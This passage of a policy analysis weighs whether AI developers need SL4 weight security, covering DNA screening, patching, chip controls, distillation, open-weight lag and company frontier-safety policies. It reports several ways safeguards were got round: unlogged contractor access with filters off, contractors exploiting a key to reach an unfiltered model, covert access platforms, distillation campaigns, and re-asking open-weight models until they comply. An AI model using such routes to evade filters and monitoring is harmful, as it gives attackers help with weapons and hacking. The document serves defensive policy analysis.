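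| Barrier | Effect on a terrorist group | Effect on a state with its own laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Large where suppliers screen well | Small; it can make DNA itself or order through a legitimate institute |
| Controls on materials and equipment | Moderate for biology, larger for chemistry | Small to moderate; purchases may reveal the programme |
| Laboratory skill | Large | Small; it employs trained staff |
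| Surveillance and countermeasures | Less damage from an attack | Less damage from an attack or an accident |

These barriers weaken the already doubtful case for protecting a model at SL4 if it only helps novices make known weapons. They offer much less protection against a model that replaces rare experts, because a government short of such experts can already get past most of the other obstacles.

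### Patching and the defender's window

In cyber security the main outside defence is to fix flaws before attackers use them. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and test it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, which describes the company's programme for defenders, notes that reports of flaws do not protect anyone on their own. In June 2026 the company argued that AI had made fixing flaws harder than finding them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*.

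AI can also write fixes. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reported that people using OpenAI's tools had marked about 70,000 findings as fixed, and that AI systems had classified more than 500,000 as resolved. The larger figure is weaker evidence because no person confirmed it, and neither figure measures how many organisations installed the fixes.

Installing a fix is often the slowest step. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack, but the ransomware still spread around the world. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. Fixing hospital scanners and factory controllers can take far longer, because a fix may require a shutdown or new safety tests, or the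 manufacturer may no longer exist.

A fix can even help attackers until everyone has installed it. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, then exploit it against anyone who hasn't updated. Astra's perfect score at turning known browser flaws into exploits suggests that leading models are very good at this last step. A stolen model is therefore still somewhat useful against people who are slow to update, even if defenders have already found every flaw it could find.

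OpenAI says the world is now in a "defender's window", which its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) defines as a limited time to put advanced AI in defenders' hands before strong offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for defensive work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

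Rescorla is less optimistic, and thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time, despite progress in using AI to secure software. The two views are compatible, since defenders can have better models than attackers and still be at a disadvantage because installing fixes takes so long. Any lead defenders have in models is also unlikely to last long. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI expects models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

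Theft can cut short the defenders' head start. A state that steals a model on the day defenders get it can search the same software at the same time, and it needs only one flaw they haven't fixed. Weight security is therefore worth most in the first months. Suppose a theft on the first day would add $2 billion of harm, with a fifth of that coming from systems nobody can update in time, and that defenders halve the rest every three months. In the invented example from earlier sections, SL4 pays for itself while a state theft would add at least $1 billion of harm. The harm from a new theft would fall below that level after a little over four months. If half the original harm came from systems nobody could update, it would never fall below that level.

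A developer that expects to release several such models, each with its own window, needs SL4 in place before the first window opens. New software also brings new flaws, so a stolen model can keep finding flaws introduced after the theft.

### Chips needed to run stolen weights

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so any estimate of how many chips a thief would need to run one depends on assumptions. For example, a model with two trillion weights of one byte each would take up two terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so fifteen could just hold the weights, and sixteen, or two standard servers, would leave some room for the model's working memory.

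A loaded copy can serve many users at the same time because the chips can read the weights once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. The table assumes that each copy can run 50 AI agents at a time and that a chip costs $3 an hour to rent.

| Loaded copies | Agents at work | H200 chips | Rental cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 16,000 | $420 million |
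| 20,000 | 1 million | 320,000 | $8.4 billion |

If each copy could run only ten agents, the same number of agents would take five times as many chips. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve the number of chips but lower the quality somewhat.

On these assumptions, chips are hardly a barrier to hacking. Astra broke into a browser in 41 hours using up to 64 agents, which would take two loaded copies, or 32 chips. Renting them for that long would cost about $4,000. A criminal group could afford this, but it would need to find a cloud company that didn't ask what it was running. Biological weapons research also needs few chips, because a small team can read only a limited number of answers.

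AI research needs far more chips, because the agents' experiments take chips beyond those that run the agents, and training a successor can occupy a large data centre for months. A gang with 16 chips could run 50 capable AI researchers but would have almost no chips left for their experiments. Using a model throughout a country's economy or armed forces also takes chips on the scale of the bottom row of the table. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* distinguishes building a good model from serving it to the world, and reports that Chinese labs are critically short of computing power for serving. Running a stolen model would use the same scarce chips.

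### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and both loosened and tightened the rules in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell H200s and less advanced chips to China. Exporters must show, among other things, that the computing power they send will be no more than half of what they ship to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help China build better frontier models.

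Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August the American government was mapping how they did this legally in other countries. A new rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

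Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

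The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

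An H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That is enough for 47 loaded copies, or about 2,400 agents on the assumptions above. Training a leading model takes many more chips, with fast links between them. Separate copies of a finished model don't need fast links to one another, so a company could spread them across several unlinked data centres and stay below the threshold in each. The rule is therefore a better barrier to training a model than to running a stolen one.

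An intelligence service would probably run stolen weights on chips at home, because a foreign company might notice them running in its data centre. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is around a million chips. Taking 2 per cent of them from other users would be enough to run more than 1,000 copies of the stolen model.

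Chip controls are more useful for limiting what China could build with a stolen model. In the earlier example of automated AI research, a rival with a fifth of the developer's computing power stole the model, and the developer needed a little over seven months to regain its nine-month lead. If controls held the rival to a tenth, the developer would need about four months, again assuming that the pace of research varies with the square root of computing power.

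The November rule also removed most of the unenforced January 2025 framework from the regulations, including the export classification for model weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Joe Khawam argues that controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true after weights are stolen, and chips are the most obvious candidate for a chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will remain one, because developers are learning to do more with fewer chips and a grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

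### Whom the barriers constrain

Most of these barriers constrain non-state actors more than states. A government can employ biologists, synthesise DNA itself and take over a data centre, while a terrorist group has to buy or rent what it needs from people who may refuse.

Software fixes and vaccines work regardless of who the attacker is. An intelligence service can't exploit a fixed flaw any more than a gang can, although it has other ways in, such as bribing an employee. States also differ in what they could do with a stolen model. North Korea, for example, could use one for weapons or cyberattacks, but it lacks the chips for a large programme of AI research. The risk from a theft depends on whether the thief already has the people and equipment that the model cannot supply.

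This unevenness limits how much outside barriers can change the decision about SL4. In the earlier invented example, SL4 cost $500 million a year and prevented harm worth $100 million from a criminal group and $1 billion from a state. Suppose outside barriers cut the harm from the criminals' thefts by 80 per cent and the harm from the state's by 10 per cent. The benefit of SL4 falls from $1.1 billion to $920 million, still well above its cost.

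The result changes if the only reason to defend against a state is that it might pass the weights on. The harm from theft by a state then depends on what a non-state actor could do with the model, which these barriers reduce. In the earlier example of onward transfer, SL4 was worth its cost at a 30 per cent chance of transfer if a non-state actor with the weights would add $2 billion of harm. If better screening halves that harm, the required chance rises to 80 per cent. Good biological barriers can therefore remove the need to defend a model against states, but only if the state itself would gain little from the model.

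### Whether a developer may rely on outside defences

A developer that ignores outside defences will overestimate the harm from a theft and may spend money on security when it would do more good elsewhere. Tests of a model's dangers already take some barriers into account. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, measured what they could do with the skills and equipment they had. Rescorla argues that managing the misuse of open-weight models has to focus on its downstream effects.

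The main objection to relying on a downstream defence is that someone other than the developer can withdraw it. The federal policy on DNA screening, the mRNA projects and the presumption against selling H200s to China all changed within about a year. The developer can then tighten its security, but that doesn't help if someone has already stolen the weights. If a defence has a one in five chance of lapsing each year, it has a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years. A stolen cyber model may be out of date long before then, but help with a pathogen could stay dangerous for as long as the pathogen does.

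AI companies and DNA companies might also each let their own protections weaken because they rely on the other's. An AI company might accept weaker security because DNA companies screen their orders, while DNA companies put off expensive improvements because AI models refuse dangerous requests. A government could prevent this by testing both and publishing the results, but neither company can do so alone.

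A developer should rely on an outside defence only to the extent that recent tests have shown it works, and only against thieves it constrains. The developer also needs some reason to expect the defence to last as long as the stolen capability would stay dangerous. Screening that catches 97 per cent of risky orders at the companies that use it should count for nothing at companies that don't, and for little against a government with its own equipment.

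Outside defences can be a good reason to delay the most disruptive restrictions on researchers, because researchers could adopt those restrictions fairly quickly if the defences failed. But they are a poor reason to delay ordering SL4 hardware, because officials can cancel a defence programme much faster than a developer can replace it.

A developer can also pay to strengthen the defences it relies on, as OpenAI is doing with its $1 billion commitment, which is twice the yearly cost of SL4 in the invented example. Weight security protects only against theft of that developer's model, while fixing a hospital's software also protects the hospital from attackers using open-weight models or models from other companies. Spending on outside defences therefore does more good, relative to spending on weight security, when comparable models are about to become widely available than when the developer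 is far ahead.

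## Getting the capability without stealing the weights

A state can sometimes get a capability without stealing the developer's weights, by downloading a comparable model, using the developer's own product, training a model on the product's answers, or stealing an equally good model from a less careful company. Stolen research ideas would also help, but the state would still have to build the model itself. If one of these routes works, the developer may pay for SL4 and prevent almost no harm, because stealing its weights would give the state little that it could not get another way.

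### Using the product

Misusing a product takes no hacking and no chips, so a small group can do it as well as a government can. Someone can open an account under a false name, look for a jailbreak, or pose as a legitimate researcher to join a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted people a less restricted model. They may also be able to get access by taking a job with a contractor that has it.

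The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker at the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations, and nobody was reviewing what they asked because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

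After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale. But Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models before April 2026, which would have been far easier than stealing the weights. During those eleven months, better weight security would have done little to stop an attacker from getting help with a known weapon. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

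Restricted models can leak in the same way. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without its biological filters.

States already use commercial models for research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One platform gave dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, covert access to Anthropic's models from countries where the company doesn't offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

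The filters still made a difference. They blocked a request for help with research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and the platform's developer began sending such requests to more permissive models. A researcher working on bird flu had to use two of Anthropic's weaker models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. But the filters did little to stop researchers who were redesigning toxins, because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. Using a product can therefore be a better substitute for stealing the weights when an expert is working on something new, unless the developer blocks most biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

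For ordinary work, access to a product built on a model gives a state nearly everything the weights would. The Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted to analyse one person's movements in footage from hundreds of cameras. That customer got help from a leading American model without stealing anything or knowing which model had answered.

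### Distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cyber-defence agency, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' outputs. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have collected billions of tokens since late 2024, and they consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They think the Chinese government probably knows about it, a weaker claim than saying that it directs the work.

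Some of the warning's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The general finding has more support, since Anthropic separately describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies, five of which the agencies also name. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them.

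| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

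SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company, probably to collect the conversations.

Weight security does not stop any of this, because the answers leave through the same channel as every other customer's. If each exchange averaged 1,000 words, or about six kilobytes, Alibaba's exchanges would total roughly 0.9 terabytes of text. SL4's limit on outgoing data would have to allow that much through, even though it is comparable to the size of a model's weights.

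Distillation copies skills and habits of reasoning, but not the original model's safeguards. The companies mostly wanted Claude's written reasoning, coding and ability to carry out long tasks. Anthropic's experiments suggest that copying general reasoning also transfers other abilities, so a distilled model can become more dangerous in biology or hacking even if the copied answers contain little about either.

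But a distilled copy is incomplete. The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights were released, which puts it level with a model older than Fable 5. Filters also limit what a company can copy. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking ability, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use.

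Distillation is of little direct use to an organisation that can't train a large model, so it helps China's companies, and through them its government, far more than it helps a terrorist group. But if a company publishes the new model's weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai do, everyone else benefits too.

### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can use an open-weight model, including people who could never steal anything from an AI company. How long a closed model's weights are worth guarding therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things.

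The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. He took the leading open-weight models' scores on a combined index of tests and looked up when a public closed model had first matched them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. In May, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the lag had averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

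The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. At least in hacking, that result counts against the blogger's view that GLM-5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 came out only four months before GLM-5.3.

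| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In the invented example from earlier sections, the benefits of SL4 equaled its costs when a theft would give the state a lead of a little under five months. If the state's best substitute is an open-weight model, a lag of three or four months in general capabilities is too short to justify SL4, but a lag of six or seven months in hacking is long enough. AISI's range includes lags on both sides of that break-even point.

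A few weeks can therefore change the decision. The estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a spy can steal the model earlier, so they understate the head start that theft gives. OpenAI disclosed Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before it released the model. Adding a month for this to a general lag of four months would bring the total to about the break-even point.

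The lag also varies with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Mozilla found that task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models, which would mean the gap is closing. But METR's more recent figure for leading models is 3.6 months, so the difference may already have disappeared.

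None of these studies measured ability in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. A company that relies on open-weight models to justify weaker security should therefore test those models for the specific capability at issue.

An open-weight model that is months behind the frontier can still do a lot of harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release. Guarding another model with the same skill would not keep that skill from anyone with $1,000. American policy may do little to change this, since the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

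### A less guarded developer

A state that cannot break into one company can try another with an equal model. If it succeeds, it gets the same capability just as quickly.

Suppose three companies have equally good models, so a state needs to steal a copy from only one of them. As in the earlier example, one attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success against SL3 and a 15 per cent chance against SL4.

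| Companies at SL4 | Chance of theft if the state tries all three | Chance if it tries only the least protected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 40% |
| One | 69% | 40% |
| Two | 57% | 40% |
| All three | 39% | 15% |

The first company to pay for SL4 reduces the danger least. If the state always picks the weakest target, spending by the first two companies doesn't reduce the danger at all until the third also pays. This is a good reason for Anthropic and Google to address their SL4 recommendations to the whole industry, but it also gives each company an excuse to wait for the others.

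People trying to get around product safeguards choose the weakest ones. Z.ai's staff switched models because they thought the safeguards elsewhere were weaker, and the platform for life scientists sent refused requests to a more permissive competitor. Breaking into a company is harder than opening another account, but a state would have the same reason to look for the easiest target.

The way companies measure risk can make this worse. Mowshowitz notes with approval that Anthropic's August risk report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other developers exist. But marginal risk is a misleading measure for theft if every company relies on it. Each of the three companies could reason, correctly, that losing its weights would add little because a state could rob one of the others. All three would then stay at SL3, and the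 chance of theft would stay at 78 per cent. A company should ask how much harm a theft would add if its peers were also well protected, and push for a rule requiring that protection.

### What theft still adds

Stolen weights come without filters, account checks or monitoring, and Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without these safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer can also end the misuse of its product, but it could never cut off a stolen copy. When Anthropic learned that the contractors had gained access to Mythos Preview, it cut them off within 90 minutes.

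This is a strong reply to the argument from product misuse, but it doesn't help against the other routes. A distilled model also lacks the original's safeguards. When AISI tested open-weight models, their safeguards caused only occasional refusals, and repeating a request a few times was enough to get past them.

The stronger argument for protecting weights, despite distillation and open-weight models, is that a stolen model is complete and works immediately. Alibaba needed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to reach a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day with Claude. With the weights, it could have generated as many itself. If each exchange took a minute and each copy ran 50 at a time, as assumed for the chip estimates, this would take about 42 copies, or some 670 H200 chips. Alibaba would also have seen Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic now summarises to make distillation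 harder. A thief could therefore use the stolen model directly and also distil from it faster.

Attackers can also steal models that nobody outside the company can use. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index. Mowshowitz equates that gap to roughly a month of progress, but suspects it understates Model 2's ability. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A rival can't jailbreak or distil a model like this without first getting inside the company, and any open-weight equivalent will come later.

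If another developer has an equally capable model and weaker security, attackers could steal that model instead. Because this is also theft, only better security at that developer would help.

### Which triggers hold up

The case for protecting weights holds up best for automated AI research. The models that are best at it may never become products, and a few months matter more when progress is fast. At Anthropic's example rates, three months bring a 1.7-fold gain at the ordinary pace and a threefold gain at the doubled pace. However, Alibaba and Z.ai have already used Claude to improve their own training systems, which weakens the argument for protecting a public model that only speeds up research. This matters less for an internal model that could do most of the research itself.

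Cyber offence is also a reason to protect a model's weights, but only for a limited time. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, they will match Astra around March or April 2027. Until then, even a short delay helps defenders. Protecting the weights is much less useful for a model whose abilities GLM 5.3 already has.

For biological and chemical weapons, the lower threshold, help with known weapons, becomes an even weaker reason for SL4, since the developer's own products and contractors may leak the same help. If open-weight models catch up within six months, the chance of onward transfer before then is only about 5 per cent, at the assumed rate of 10 per cent a year. The higher threshold remains better justified as long as products withhold the most dangerous help and open-weight models cannot replace a rare expert. Nobody has published a good measurement of whether open-weight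 models can do that, so this trigger needs to be checked more often than the others.

The objection is strongest against general strategic value as a trigger. Companies distil the broad abilities that make a model useful throughout an economy, open-weight models match those abilities soonest, and a foreign official can often use them through an ordinary account. The exception is a specialised military model, such as one for finding submarines, that its developer never offers to the public. A rival would have no product to misuse and nothing to download, so it would have to build its own model or steal one.

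## What company policies and laws now require

Anthropic and Google both recommend SL4 for models that automate AI research, the capability that most strongly justifies defence against states. Neither company promises to reach SL4 on its own. The European Union, California and New York require large developers to protect their model weights, or to publish how they do it, but mostly let them decide which attackers to defend against.

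### Security levels in company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most detailed policies. In 2025, Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, published its *Risk Management Framework*.

| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: advice to the industry | Known weapons: precautions against opportunistic theft. Novel weapons: roughly SL4 | No threshold | Roughly SL4 |
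| Anthropic, July 2026: its own plan | At least its ASL-3 protections for both | No threshold | Research projects on security; no level promised |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: "High" controls. Critical: halt development until a standard exists | Same | Same |
| Google, 2026 | Slightly above SL2 | Slightly above SL2 | Acceleration: SL3. Automation: SL4 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High risk: protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Critical risk: its strongest safeguards | Same | Same |
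| Meta, February 2025 | Few people with access; protection against hacking as far as practicable | Same | No threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | Protection against a motivated non-state actor, whatever the model can do | Same | Same |

These policies change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Meta published a new framework in 2026, but the table shows its earlier approach. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, but gave no date for the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

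OpenAI uses one security standard for every domain at the High level. This is practical, because a company can't protect a model's biology knowledge separately from its hacking skill. But once a model is High in one domain, reaching High in another doesn't require any more security. OpenAI added security controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching High for biology. It first treated a released model as High for cyber offence in February 2026, and the framework called for the same controls. A government might well want a very good research assistant and has little need for help aimed at novices, but the same standard covers both.

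Those controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists for AI research at High, so much depends on what they can stop. For weapons and hacking at High, OpenAI also requires protection against misuse. The April 2025 text still has no security standard for Critical, although OpenAI has since released a model at that level.

Google sets different security levels for different domains and gives the strongest protection to the capability that a state could exploit best. This fits the evidence on automated research. But its level for cyber offence, SL2, looks too low for a model like Astra because it is not meant to stop OC3 attackers such as crime syndicates.

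Microsoft says the industry needs more work and investment before it can protect critical-risk models against highly advanced attackers. xAI's standard is modest, but it names an attacker, so an outsider could test whether the company meets it.

No company in the table has a trigger for general strategic value. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rival's gradual gain in military or economic strength would be hard to measure and rarely immediate.

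If a model could replace scarce weapons experts, Anthropic would recommend SL4 to everyone, but in its own plan it would promise only its ASL-3 standard. As defined in Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target the company, which are the attackers SL4 is for. Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and to advise policymakers on detecting them early.

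OpenAI's revision may not deal with theft directly either. In announcing it, OpenAI described three kinds of safeguard: monitoring, alignment and security. It defined security as measures that limit what AI systems can access or affect, so their main purpose is to contain the model, though many also hinder thieves. OpenAI has cut the number of accounts with permanent privileges, removed vulnerable shared services, and designed its networks so that compromising one program isn't enough to reach the internet. A spy who broke into one program would face the same obstacle. But a model can't bribe an engineer with a foreign government's money or tamper with a chip at the factory, so a company that tests its defences only against its own models will miss some of the attacks a state could make.

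### SL4 and the strongest states

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research calls for more security than SL4 can provide. Developers would need a strong argument that neither the product nor stolen weights would significantly raise anyone's chance of causing a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. The policy says this would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but SL4 is not meant to stop the top-priority operations that the strongest states are likely to launch against such a model.

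The recommendation for novel weapons doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to stop well-funded and well-staffed attackers in general, and SL4 is suited to stopping most of them. Anthropic has therefore named the same level for two groups of attackers that differ greatly in strength. Its 2025 policy was more careful. For the most advanced level of automated research, it required at least the ASL-4 standard, which was meant to stop theft by states, and Anthropic expected that something stronger might be necessary. The current version omits that warning.

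Feasibility may be one reason Anthropic named SL4 rather than SL5. When explaining its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. But Anthropic calls its advice to the industry ambitious and doesn't promise to follow it alone, so it could have named SL5 as the goal. Readers who see only SL4 may think it is enough.

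The policy's exemption for states inside a credible safety regime offers a better explanation. If the strongest states had joined one, SL4 might be enough against everyone else. No such regime exists yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other (Amodei, 2026), but a hotline doesn't bind either country's intelligence services. By the policy's test, a developer today would therefore need more than SL4.

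A developer could also argue that the policy limits the chance of catastrophe, and that a theft need not lead to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading state's possession of the model would raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that the state's best operation has a 50 per cent chance of success against SL4 and a 10 per cent chance against SL5. The risk of theft then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe under SL4 and 0.2 points under SL5. The policy doesn't set a threshold for "significant", but its examples of catastrophe are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and one percentage point is a large increase in the chance of such events.

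When the stated goal and the named security level conflict, the goal should take priority because it describes what the protection is for. A developer whose model automates AI research would then need either SL5, with SL4 as a step towards it, or good evidence that the strongest states won't make stealing the model a top priority.

### Anthropic's change of commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. The rewritten policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4, which Williams and Freund describe as an earlier commitment, is now among the recommendations for the industry.

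Anthropic made the change partly because of cost. It had found the ASL-3 protections affordable, but thought it might be impossible to meet the higher levels alone. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but stronger models are available by the time a trial ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act with it. That case was hard to make because Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed one, and politics in Washington had shifted towards competitiveness and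 growth.

The policy itself gives a more general argument, that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops to improve its protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

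This argument has some force for weight security, because a state can steal from the least protected of several equally advanced companies. But if one company is well ahead, the state can't steal an equally advanced model elsewhere, so that company's security matters whatever its competitors do. The argument is therefore weakest for the leading company, and Anthropic has often been in or near the lead.

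Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. Besides promising to delay if it has a clear lead, it promises to match its competitors' protections if every competitor whose models automate research, or soon will, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would delay its own models until it had matched them. This promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show this. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at similar cost, it promises a "significant effort" but not necessarily a delay. So if Google alone reached SL4, Anthropic would have to try to follow but could keep releasing models. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

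Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* in February that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. His objection applies well to security, because SL4 takes years to prepare and a company can always postpone the start.

Another objection is that other companies may copy the decision to drop a promise, as they may have copied earlier promises. In describing what its policy had achieved, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones within months of the first version.

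Events since then partly support Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would delay its newest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it because its safeguards were not good enough. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. No rule required the delay, so a company can slow down without a binding commitment. But the delay was mainly to improve the filters that block misuse, and six weeks is far less than it would take to install new hardware and vet staff for SL4.

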